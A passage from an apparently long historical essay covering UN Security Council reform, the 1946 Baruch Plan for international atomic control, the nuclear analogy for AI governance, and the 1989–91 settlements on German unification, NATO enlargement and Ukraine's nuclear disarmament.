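The 1963 vote to enlarge the Security Council is the best evidence that the permanent members can give way. Dozens of former colonies had joined the UN and wanted more elected seats on the Council. France and the Soviet Union voted against the enlargement, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four ratified it within two years. Refusing would have annoyed a large bloc of new states in the middle of the Cold War, and the permanent members gave up very little, since they kept their own seats and vetoes.

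Nobody has changed the permanent membership. In 1997 the Assembly's president, Razali Ismail of Malaysia, proposed five new permanent members without a veto. In 2005 Brazil, Germany, India and Japan asked for permanent seats for themselves and two African countries, and offered not to use a veto for at least fifteen years. The African Union wanted two permanent seats with the veto from the start. Italy, Pakistan and several others opposed permanent seats for their neighbours and proposed adding only elected ones. None of these plans reached a vote. The rest of the membership shares responsibility for this with the five permanent members, because it has not agreed on a plan for them to accept or reject.

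In September 2024 the Assembly adopted a Pact for the Future, in which it promised to reform the Council, with particular attention to Africa, but set no date and no number of seats. Two years later the same five countries still hold the permanent seats. In May 2026 campaigners at the Global Governance Forum published a complete replacement for the Charter, the *Second UN Charter* (2026). The Forum also argues, in *Reinventing the United Nations*, that reviewing the existing Charter is more feasible than most observers believe.

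A review conference is now easier to call in one respect. In 1945, calling one took seven Security Council votes, and the Council had only six elected members, so at least one permanent member had to agree. It now takes nine votes, and there are ten elected members. If two-thirds of the General Assembly agreed, the elected members could call a conference over the objections of all five permanent members. Each permanent member could still refuse to ratify whatever the conference proposed.

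## Atomic energy, 1946: the attempt at international control that failed

Delegates signed the UN Charter in San Francisco less than a month before the United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Charter has no rules for atomic weapons. For the next four years only the United States had the bomb. Britain and Canada had some of the knowledge and raw materials, but not the weapons or the plants that made them. American officials seriously proposed handing this monopoly to an international body, but no settlement followed.

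The first steps went quickly. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders called for international control, arguing that there was no adequate defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. Stalin agreed to a UN commission in December, and the General Assembly created one with twelve members on 24 January 1946.

### Owning the dangerous part

The US government needed a plan to bring to the commission, so Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson for one. The committee gave the job to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a government power agency. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. They finished their plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March 1946 after seven weeks of work.

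In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) abandoned the idea that they and most people at the time had started from, which was to ban the bomb and send inspectors to check. They gave it up because making reactor fuel and making bomb material involve nearly the same steps for much of the process. Inspectors would have to know a plant as well as its operators did and then detect a change of purpose. By one estimate, guarding a single uranium separation plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Good scientists would not want the job, and every visit would remind the host country that others doubted its word.

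The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries and any plant that could make bomb material. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive tracers and running small research reactors. Eventually they could run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which contained an additive that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought a government that diverted the fuel from one such station would need two or three years to make a few bombs from it.

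Under a ban on bombs enforced by inspectors, a government could legally mine uranium, and the inspectors would have to track the ore to show that none of it ended up in a bomb. If only the Authority could mine uranium, finding a government's mine would be enough to prove a violation because, in the consultants' words, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". A bomb programme also needs refineries, separation plants or reactors, and a weapons laboratory, so other governments would have several chances to notice it.

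This warning system relied on the physical fact that uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. The consultants acknowledged that control would be far harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country around them. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles across many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, other governments could take over the ones on theirs. This would have put plants that could make bomb material in countries that had none. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN commission, estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Other governments would have seen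 the seizure, whereas a program started from nothing could have stayed secret. The plan would therefore have been safer only if those governments acted on the warning, and the consultants wrote little about how they would.

### Baruch's terms

Baruch, a financier, spoke to the commission on 14 June 1946. His speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) kept the Authority but allowed it "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, whereas the consultants had insisted that it own the main plants. His largest addition was a proposal to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and to prevent permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing them.

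Baruch also set a firmer order of events. The consultants had proposed that the United States share its knowledge in stages, with theory first and bomb design last, but they left open when it would stop making bombs. Baruch said the United States would stop, and dispose of its existing bombs, only once the control system was working and the punishments were in place. Most disclosures would wait until governments had ratified the treaty. He added that everything was subject to American "constitutional processes", a serious condition given that the Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and again in 1920.

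Six governments announced their approval within five days, according to Smith (1946), a telegram from the American embassy in Moscow titled *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*. Time's *international faces to the sun* reported that some delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

### Gromyko's terms and the December vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June. He proposed a convention to ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. Governments would consider how to make sure everyone complied only after the convention was in operation, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. He also rejected any change to the veto.

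That summer he said at a meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection, which could not guarantee peace (Papers Past, *ATOMIC ENERGY*). He also objected to the American position that other countries must accept the whole plan or get no ban at all (Ashburton Guardian, *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*, 1946).

The Soviet position on inspection softened in the autumn. The historian David Holloway describes the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables from Stalin's personal papers. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned Moscow that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". In November he approved a proposal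 for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

Baruch was by then pressing for a decision before the end of the year. On 30 December the commission adopted his main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In the *New York Herald Tribune*, Peter Kihss (1946, in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*) presented the vote as a triumph for the American plan and noted that Gromyko now accepted majority voting for the inspectors' everyday decisions, though not for punishments. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report.

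### Which side would go first

A deal required the Soviet Union to open its territory and leave all dangerous atomic work to the Authority, and it required the United States to give up its bombs. Each government wanted the other to go first.

Under the sequence Baruch proposed, the Authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium. The Soviet government would admit foreign geologists, hand over its mines and end its own bomb programme. If the Americans then decided that the controls were still inadequate, they would have kept their bombs, plants and trained staff. The Soviet Union would have lost years of work. Even if it expelled the Authority, foreigners would know where its mines and industry were, which could help an enemy choose targets.

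Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs and stop making more before the two sides agreed on inspection. If the Soviet government then found fault with every proposal for inspection, the Americans would have given up their advantage without being able to tell whether the Soviet Union was secretly building bombs, as in fact it was. They would still know how to make bombs and could probably resume production long before any other country had started. Their risk was therefore more temporary than the Soviet one, but it was still a lot to ask of them.

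Negotiators usually handle such a problem by dividing the exchange into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other stops. The General Assembly's resolution and the consultants both called for stages. Stages helped less than usual here because, when only one country has the bomb, even a few bombs give it most of the advantage. The United States could have delayed its most important concession until the last stage, while much of the Soviet exposure would have come in the first. The consultants assured American readers that the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed during the transition, and the Soviet Union objected to the plan for that same reason.

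Somebody also had to decide when each stage was complete. The December report would have given this decision to the commission, where the Soviet Union had just been in the minority in a ten-to-two split. A veto over these decisions would have protected the Soviet Union, but it would also have let either government stop the process halfway.

Barnard and colleagues treated the schedule as a separate matter for diplomats. They wrote that the order of steps might decide whether governments accepted the plan, but not whether it worked. This is the weakest part of an otherwise careful report, because the plan could not protect anyone unless the Soviet Union joined.

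### How long the monopoly would last

The value of the American offer depended on how soon other countries could build a bomb, and American experts disagreed. The consultants reported that the situation would change profoundly in "five to twenty years", or between 1951 and 1966. Some people thought that hardly any other country had the industry to build one. Acheson's committee estimated that the first American disclosures might save up to a year for a country able to build atomic weapons within five years, but it seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could move that fast. Baruch spoke only of "several years".

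The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about a year and a half before the earliest date in the consultants' range and four years after Stalin began a crash programme. That time matches the committee's figure for a well-equipped country that had received the first disclosures, and Soviet spies had obtained information from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme.

### Why no deal followed

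One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. He had ordered his own bomb ten months before Baruch spoke. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the UN talks closely, but Holloway cautions that this does not show they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding counterproposal would help. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. But he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons", which leaves open how Stalin would have answered an American offer to disarm early, since no American government made one.

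Others blame Baruch's terms. Kihss wrote at the time that the veto over punishment was the only major disagreement left, and Baruch would have lost little by dropping his demand to remove it. Punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would probably have meant war under any voting rule. The December report also acknowledged that a grave violation might give other countries the right to defend themselves, which they could do without the Council's permission. But dropping the demand would not have settled whether the ban on atomic weapons or international control came first. In November 1948 a draft directive for the Soviet delegation still rejected quotas on atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons.

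A third explanation is that the American monopoly would end too soon to be worth much in a bargain, so the Soviet Union did better to wait. Ikenberry accepts that this may sometimes be true for weaker states. The Soviet government could hope to have a bomb within a few years without admitting foreign geologists. Some Americans expected the monopoly to last twenty years and so had reason to demand a great deal for it, but Stalin had reason to offer very little because the Soviet Union was making progress on its own bomb.

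The first and third explanations support each other. Stalin would probably have refused because he expected to have a bomb soon anyway. Baruch's terms seem to have mattered less, though they made the refusal easier to defend in public. This is uncertain, because historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) make this point in *International Control of Powerful Technology* and call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. They also find that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had.

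### The more modest arrangements that followed

According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a forum post on AI policy, the chance for a central authority ended with the Soviet test of 1949. December 1946 seems a better date, if the chance ever existed. The UN dissolved its commission in 1952.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is much weaker than the Authority would have been. It promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and inspects plants that countries run themselves, which is close to the arrangement Lilienthal's group rejected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave the agency's inspectors a larger role. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection and promise not to acquire them, and in return can use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which are also the permanent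 members of the Security Council, promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

Under the NPT, countries without the bomb act at once and those with it act later, on no fixed date, which is much the order Baruch wanted. Neither superpower had to give up its own weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both gained from keeping the bomb from spreading (cited in Hatz's 2025 literature review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

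The consultants saw "no prospect of security" in agreements that relied on inspection alone. That now looks too pessimistic about the spread of the bomb, since only nine states have nuclear weapons after eighty years, though this is partly because of alliances. It looks more accurate about the great powers' own arsenals, which the IAEA does not control.

The NPT originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons can no longer let it expire if the nuclear powers do not disarm. They can still push for disarmament at the review conferences, held roughly every five years, but these work by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

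The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Its president, Đỗ Hùng Việt of Vietnam, had produced four drafts. The last would have done little more than reaffirm the treaty and earlier decisions, according to Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026). The United States insisted on references to Iran's nuclear programme, which apparently prevented agreement (Arms Control Association, *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome*, 2026). Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision on improving the reviews (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*, 2026). Việt called the third failure "disastrous for this regime" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*,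 2026). The treaty is still legally in force.

### The nuclear analogy for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about powerful technologies, including AI. They conclude that a government may adopt a plan that would normally look naive if the technology is shocking enough and international politics is already in crisis. Such support can be shallow or cynical, but they think a plan may need backing from people who care mainly about national power. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was one of the officials who signed the letter recommending Lilienthal's report. They found that secrecy, domestic politics and bad information shaped policy more than any grand strategy. They also warn that a government that tries to cooperate may give away technical or diplomatic advantages and get nothing back.

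Zaidi and Dafoe add that this is in effect a single case, so the way officials reasoned is better evidence than the fact that they failed. They list many differences between the technologies, including that private companies lead AI development, the science is more public, and compliance looks harder to verify. In 1946 everyone also knew what had happened to Hiroshima. In the long run, it may matter more that additional nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, while Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being strategically useful. If they are right, rivals in AI may never reach the kind of stalemate that made the NPT possible.

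Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that people disagree about the dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but defends the comparison because it can supply concepts, widen the range of plans that people consider, and show what is unlikely to work. She also reports a warning that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it preserves one country's lead. Her defence is reasonable, but she left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth or without making recommendations for AI, so her sample was less likely to include writers who think the comparison useless.

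Several of the works that Hatz covers compare advanced computer chips to uranium, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and a trained AI model can leak as a computer file. The 1946 warning system would also be hard to copy, because it depended on outlawing every national uranium mine before a large civilian industry existed. Companies in many countries already use AI chips lawfully, so finding a building full of them does not show that anyone has broken a rule.

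## 1989 to 1991: extending Western institutions after the Cold War

The Cold War ended without a surrender or an armistice. Between 1989 and 1991 the Soviet Union lost its allies in eastern Europe, let a united Germany join the opposing alliance, and then broke up with thousands of nuclear weapons still on its soil. In response, Western governments created few new institutions and mostly extended two existing ones: the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the American-led military alliance dating from 1949, and the European Community, the economic bloc that became part of a new European Union (EU) in 1993.

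| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 November 1989 | East Germany opens the Berlin Wall |
| 9 and 10 February 1990 | US Secretary of State James Baker and then West German Chancellor Helmut Kohl meet the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Moscow |
| 18 March 1990 | Conservative parties that want quick unification win East Germany's elections |
| 16 July 1990 | Kohl and Gorbachev announce that a united Germany may stay in NATO |
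| 12 September 1990 | Six governments sign the treaty on Germany |
| 3 October 1990 | Germany unites |
| 1 July 1991 | The Soviet Union and its former allies dissolve the Warsaw Pact, their military alliance |
| 25 December 1991 | Gorbachev resigns, and the Soviet Union ceases to exist the next day |

The Wall opened partly by accident. USC Dornsife's *The Fall of the Wall and Its Legacy* (2009) describes a rambling press conference at which reporters asked Günter Schabowski, a spokesman for the East German leadership, when new travel rules would take effect. He looked through his papers and answered, "Immediately, right away." By 7:03 that evening, news agencies were reporting that the Wall was open.

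### Why nobody called a peace conference

The Soviet Union was weakening, but it had not been defeated and did not have to accept other countries' terms. *Exposing the myth of Western betrayal of Russia over NATO's eastern enlargement* (Spohr, 2022) notes that the Soviet Union had 380,000 soldiers in East Germany. It also had legal rights over Germany as one of the four victors of 1945. Other governments needed its consent, and they could bargain for it more easily in private.

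The Allies had never made a peace treaty with Germany after 1945, so World History Commons' *Treaty on the Final Settlement with Respect to Germany* (1990) calls the 1990 agreement the final peace agreement of the Second World War. A full peace conference would have included dozens of countries that had fought Nazi Germany. Kohl's government wanted to avoid this, partly because a 1953 debt agreement had postponed these countries' reparations claims until a final settlement.

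The talks, which diplomats called "Two Plus Four", therefore had six participants: the two German states, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. The Italian and Dutch foreign ministers complained about their exclusion. Poland, which had a particular interest in Germany's borders, took part in one of the four ministerial meetings.

The closest thing to a general conference came in November 1990, when the leaders of 34 countries met in Paris under the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). This forum dated from the 1970s and included the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every other European country. The leaders signed a charter of shared principles and gave the CSCE a small secretariat. Germany had united six weeks earlier.

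### Competing designs for Europe

The historian Mary Sarotte interviewed more than thirty participants and noticed that they kept using architectural metaphors such as "common European home". She treats 1989 and 1990 as an architectural competition among four designs.

The Soviet Union, with some support from Britain and France, wanted to restore joint control of Germany by the four victors of 1945, an idea that horrified both German states. Kohl proposed reviving an older German form, a confederation in which the two states would remain independent at first and unite later. Gorbachev's design, the most ambitious, would have replaced both NATO and the Warsaw Pact with new pan-European institutions, and the CSCE was the obvious body to build on. The fourth design, which Sarotte calls "prefab", was to install existing Western institutions in the east.

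Gorbachev's ideas about Germany's place in this plan kept changing. In February 1990 he told Kohl it would be foolish to have one part of Germany in NATO and the other in the Warsaw Pact, and suggested that the country belong to neither. By May he was suggesting that a united Germany belong to both. East Germany's civic groups had their own domestic plans, which Times Higher Education's *1989* (2009) lists among the alternatives that lost.

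On 31 December 1989 President François Mitterrand of France proposed another version of a wider Europe, a European confederation that would include the Soviet Union but not the United States. He held a conference on it in Prague in June 1991. The Czechoslovak president, Václav Havel, and other eastern European leaders did not want to exclude the Americans. They also suspected that France was offering the confederation as a substitute for membership of the European Community, and the plan failed.

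### Why the ready-made design won

In January 1990 Gorbachev thought he had time to deal with German unification. He told his advisers that the main thing was "to drag out the process", according to Kramer (2009), in *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia*, which draws on Soviet, American and German records. One of Gorbachev's experts on Germany told the meeting that West Germans did not want unification. Four days later the East German prime minister, Hans Modrow, warned Gorbachev that events were moving at breakneck speed and that a growing part of the population no longer believed in two German states.

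About 2,000 East Germans a day were moving west in the winter of 1989–90, so any plan that took years to negotiate would have come too late to reform East Germany. A pan-European security body would have needed a treaty among 35 governments that decided by consensus. West Germany's constitution, by contrast, already contained an article that allowed other parts of Germany to join, and the East German parliament used it. Neither the European Community nor NATO needed a new accession treaty to take in East Germany, because it became part of West Germany, which already belonged to both.

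Kohl and President George H. W. Bush also worried that Gorbachev might lose power before he signed anything. The hard-line coup attempt of August 1991 showed that the fear was reasonable. The negotiators worked to a tight schedule in the summer of 1990. A Soviet foreign ministry memo, published as Dodis' *Memo for the Foreign Minister of the Soviet Union, Eduard Shevardnaze* (2019), set 15 August as the deadline for exchanging drafts so that experts could agree on a final text in early September.

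Time pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because the Americans wanted this result anyway. Sarotte's *Perpetuating U.S. Preeminence* finds that Washington and Bonn aimed to establish NATO as Europe's main security institution before alternatives could arise. Baker worried that the "real risk to NATO is CSCE", according to The National Interest's *Victor's Justice, American Style*. The rush explains why nobody had built a new security body by October 1990. Governments then had plenty of time over the following decade to build something stronger than the CSCE, and the better explanation for why they didn't is that the Americans preferred NATO, as did eastern European governments that wanted American protection.

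### The Two Plus Four Treaty

The *Two-Plus-Four Treaty on Germany* (1990; German History in Documents and Images), which the six governments signed in Moscow, made the borders of the two German states the permanent borders of the united one. Germany gave up all claims to other territory and promised a separate treaty with Poland to confirm their border. Early in 1990 the Polish prime minister had been so alarmed about the border that he called for Soviet troops to stay in Poland until the question was resolved.

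Germany repeated its promise never to make or possess nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and agreed to cut its armed forces to 370,000 within three to four years. The Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its troops by the end of 1994, and the last left that August. The four victors of 1945 gave up their remaining rights, and Germany became fully sovereign, with the right to belong to alliances.

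The hardest bargaining concerned Article 5, on eastern Germany. Until Soviet troops left, the only German forces allowed there were territorial units outside NATO's command. After that, German units assigned to NATO could move in, but without nuclear delivery systems. Foreign troops and nuclear weapons may never be "stationed" or "deployed" there.

On the last day the ministers still disagreed about what "deployed" meant, because Britain and the United States did not want to rule out NATO exercises. They resolved the disagreement with an agreed minute, according to a record in the National Security Archive. The minute leaves questions about how to apply the word to the German government, which must decide them reasonably and consider the other signatories' security interests. The argument was still going on in October 2024, when Russia complained that a naval headquarters in Rostock, with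 staff from several NATO countries, broke the treaty. Germany replied that the headquarters was German.

The treaty took effect only on 15 March 1991, after the Soviet Union had ratified it. The four powers had already suspended their rights on 1 October 1990 (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Treaty on the Final Settlement with respect to Germany*, 1991), so Germany could unite two days later without waiting for the Soviet parliament. The text has no expiry date and no procedure for amendment or withdrawal. Its terms were set in a window of less than eleven months and have lasted 36 years, a temporal leverage of about 40 so far.

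### What Western leaders told Gorbachev about NATO

The treaty does not mention NATO's future in Poland, Hungary or any other country east of Germany. Russian leaders have said since the 1990s that the West promised not to expand NATO there, and the dispute is largely about conversations from February 1990.

On 31 January Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, said in a speech that a united Germany would belong to NATO but that the alliance's jurisdiction would not extend to the country's eastern part. He had not cleared this with Kohl. Baker took up the idea, and in Moscow on 9 February he asked Gorbachev whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO with no American troops, or one inside NATO with a guarantee that the alliance's jurisdiction would not move east of its present line. Gorbachev avoided a direct answer but said that an expansion of NATO's zone would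 be undesirable, and Baker agreed. Baker used the formula "not one inch eastward" three times that day, according to the National Security Archive's *NATO Expansion* (2017).

The White House changed its position the same day. Bush's staff saw that NATO could hardly promise to defend only half of a member country, so Bush wrote to Kohl proposing a "special military status" for eastern Germany instead. But Kohl stayed closer to Baker's wording when he met Gorbachev the next day. In the Soviet record, Kohl said that NATO must not expand its sphere of activity, while in the West German record he referred only to East Germany. Gorbachev told him at that meeting that the Germans could decide on unity for themselves.

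Kramer argues that all of this concerned only East Germany. In early February the Warsaw Pact still existed, and even the new non-Communist governments in eastern Europe expected it to survive. The first official there to suggest closer ties with NATO was the Hungarian foreign minister, on 20 February. At Gorbachev's long meeting with his advisers in January, nobody raised the possibility of Soviet allies joining NATO. Kramer concludes that Gorbachev could not have sought a promise about something he had not imagined, and that the treaty replaced anything said in February.

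This is a strong argument about Baker and Gorbachev, but Kramer leaves out part of what Genscher said at a press conference with Baker on 2 February. Genscher said there was no intention of extending NATO's area eastward. Kramer quotes this and explains that Genscher meant eastern Germany. But Genscher went on to say that the same held for "all the other Eastern countries", according to Russia.Post. Baker was standing next to him and did not correct him. So at least one Western minister was already thinking beyond East Germany and said so in public.

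Spohr agrees with Kramer about the February talks but puts more weight on what came later. She sees the turning point as the end of the Warsaw Pact and then of the Soviet Union in 1991, which left the countries between Germany and Russia without any security arrangement. They pressed NATO to let them in, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, responded by reinterpreting the 1990 treaty in a letter to President Bill Clinton in September 1993. He argued that its "spirit" ruled out expansion to the east, since it allowed NATO activity only on East German territory. The treaty's text does not support that reading, because limits on one territory do not imply a ban everywhere else. Spohr's earlier article, *Precluded or precedent-setting* (2012), also rejects the claim that bringing eastern Germany into NATO set a precedent for later enlargement.

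Sarotte takes a middle position. She and Kramer agreed in a published exchange of letters that no formal pledge had come to light. But she thinks Western leaders briefly suggested a limit on NATO that may have covered eastern Europe, and that Gorbachev failed to get it in writing before they withdrew it. On this view, the Soviet side had some reason to feel misled even though it had no agreement to enforce.

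*Deal or No Deal* (Shifrinson, 2016) makes the strongest case for the Russian complaint. It argues that asking whether there was a signed pledge is too narrow, because governments routinely rely on informal assurances. Using American archives, Shifrinson finds that from spring to autumn 1990 US officials repeatedly told the Soviet Union that NATO would stay where it was and that Europe's new security arrangements would include the Soviet Union, while privately keeping their options open. He concludes that NATO's later enlargement broke the spirit of the talks.

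Savranskaya and Blanton (2017), in *NATO Expansion*, also describe "a cascade of assurances" that continued into 1991. That March, the Soviet defence minister asked the British prime minister, John Major, about eastern European interest in joining NATO, and Major replied that nothing of the sort would happen. Critics read the same documents differently. *The American Interest* (2018) found nothing in the records of the German unification talks to support the broader reading.

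Gorbachev's own statements support both sides. In the mid-1990s he said the West had promised not to expand. In 2014 he said the subject "was not discussed at all" in those years, but added that enlargement had violated the spirit of the assurances he had received.

The records seem to rule out a binding promise about eastern Europe, and Baker's famous phrase was very probably about East Germany. They also show that several Western leaders encouraged the Soviet Union to expect that NATO would not expand and that it would have a real part in European security. According to Chatham House, Yevgeny Primakov, later Russia's foreign minister, regretted that these statements had no legal force and thought that legal commitments had been possible at the time. Such commitments would have been hard to justify, because a US-Soviet promise to keep Poland out of NATO would have decided Poland's future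 without its participation, and all the governments concerned had accepted in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 that each state may choose its own alliances.

### The "grand bargain" and the money that arrived

Western governments were much more willing to pay for Soviet withdrawal than for Soviet reform. Robert Gates, Bush's deputy national security adviser, later said they had been trying to "bribe the Soviets out of Germany". Spohr puts the German package at around 100 billion marks in loans and economic aid. Part of it was settled only two days before the signing. On 7 September 1990 Kohl offered 8 billion marks towards the cost of moving the troops, but Gorbachev rejected this. On 10 September Kohl raised the offer to 12 billion plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion.

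In the spring of 1991 the political scientist Graham Allison and the economist Jeffrey Sachs, both at Harvard, campaigned for a larger exchange that became known as the grand bargain. Allison worked on the plan with the Soviet economist Grigory Yavlinsky. The main industrial democracies, the G7, would provide roughly $15 billion to $20 billion a year for three years. The Soviet Union would free its prices, cut its budget deficit, sell state companies and continue its move to democracy. Each payment would depend on reforms the Soviet government had already carried out.

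Gorbachev attended the G7 summit in London that July without having adopted Yavlinsky's programme. The G7 offered him technical advice and a special association with the IMF, but no large sum. The sceptics had a good case at this point. Gorbachev had not chosen between rival economic plans, the Soviet republics were withholding taxes from the central government, and a month later his own ministers tried to overthrow him.

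The case for refusing was weaker in 1992, once Yeltsin's government had freed most Russian prices. That April the G7 announced a $24 billion package, including a $6 billion fund to stabilise the rouble, which never opened. Much of the rest was export credits, which Russia had to repay, and postponed payments on old debt. The IMF lent $1 billion that year. Sachs, who had advised the Polish government, has often contrasted this with the help given to Poland, which got a $1 billion stabilisation fund at the start of its reforms and later had its creditor governments cancel about half its debt to them.

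Poland may not be a fair comparison, since it was much smaller and its reformers had firmer public support. Russia's central bank was also lending heavily to failing state companies in 1992, and Western money would not have stopped that. More aid would probably have reduced the hardship and some of the resentment, but it is unclear whether it would have changed Russia's politics.

### The Soviet seat in the Security Council

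The Soviet Union's permanent seat on the UN Security Council passed to Russia by letter, without a vote in the Council or the General Assembly. On 21 December 1991, leaders of eleven former Soviet republics met in Alma-Ata, Kazakhstan, where they declared that the Soviet Union was coming to an end and agreed to support Russia in taking over its UN membership. Three days later Yeltsin wrote to the secretary-general that Russia was continuing the Soviet Union's membership, including its place on the Security Council. The secretary-general circulated the letter, no member objected, and the staff changed the nameplate.

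There was a respectable legal argument against Russia taking over the Soviet seat. If the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, its membership might have ended too, and Russia would have had to apply as a new state. The UN took that position on Yugoslavia in 1992, when it refused to let Serbia and Montenegro automatically continue the old membership. They joined as a new member in 2000. Ukraine has argued since 2022 that Russia never lawfully acquired the Soviet seat.

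The other permanent members had good reasons to accept Russia's letter claiming the Soviet seat. They wanted a single government to be responsible for Soviet arms treaties and nuclear weapons. Britain and France were also reluctant to start a general discussion of who deserved a permanent seat. The republics that might have competed with Russia had already agreed to its claim, partly because they wanted recognition of their own independence. The decision was the quickest of the period, and it gave Russia a veto that later majority votes cannot remove.

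### Maastricht and the single currency

European governments bound the reunified Germany much more tightly than they bound Russia. In December 1991, two weeks before Gorbachev resigned, the leaders of the European Community agreed in the Dutch city of Maastricht on a treaty to create the European Union. Their governments signed it in February 1992, and it came into force in November 1993. It committed most members to a single currency by 1999 and limited government deficits and debt.

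A committee under Jacques Delors, the president of the European Commission, published a plan for monetary union in April 1989, seven months before the Wall opened. The euro was therefore more than a concession Kohl made to win French consent to unification, though people often describe it that way. Unification probably made Kohl more willing to accept a timetable, and it gave Mitterrand a stronger reason to demand one. Germany was giving up the currency that dominated Europe in return for its neighbours' acceptance of its new size, which is close to what Ikenberry means by strategic restraint.

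The commitment has been hard to reverse. Every member must agree to and ratify any change to the treaty, and the treaty contains no procedure for leaving the currency. During the debt crisis that began in Greece in 2009, governments had to put some new rules in separate treaties, but no country left the euro. Britain and Denmark had negotiated exemptions beforehand, which was far easier than leaving later would have been.

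### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, the world's third-largest arsenal after those of Russia and the United States. But Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine lacked the time and money to turn the warheads into a usable force. The United States and Russia both wanted the warheads removed from Ukraine.

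Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia. In return it received fuel for its nuclear power stations and American help with dismantling missiles. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia also promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same day, and the treaty's members extended it indefinitely a few months later. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

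American negotiators had insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" could imply a duty to fight. The memorandum only commits its signatories to consult if questions arise about the promises, and to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone attacks or threatens Ukraine with nuclear weapons. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the consultations and Russia did not attend.

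The order of the exchange was very unfavourable to Ukraine, which gave up its nuclear warheads within two years in return for promises that the other parties had to keep indefinitely. The Soviet Union had refused a similar sequence in 1946, when it rejected the Baruch Plan. Ukraine was much less able to refuse because it was nearly bankrupt and needed Western recognition.

### NATO enlargement and the wars in Ukraine

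NATO had 16 members in 1990 and has 32 now. Enlargement was still undecided when the Soviet Union dissolved, although historians disagree about how far the Bush administration had moved towards it by 1992. Much of the pressure to enlarge came from eastern European governments. Havel complained of "living in a vacuum", and President Lech Wałęsa of Poland warned that a newly aggressive Russia would turn on Ukraine and Poland, as Service recounts.

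Russia's position on NATO enlargement wavered. In August 1993 Yeltsin said in Warsaw that countries had the right to choose their alliances, and American officials took this as permission to enlarge NATO. Within weeks he was asking Clinton for a pan-European security system instead. The Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation open to Russia, turned out to be a step towards enlargement, but documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that American officials had led Yeltsin to believe it was an alternative.

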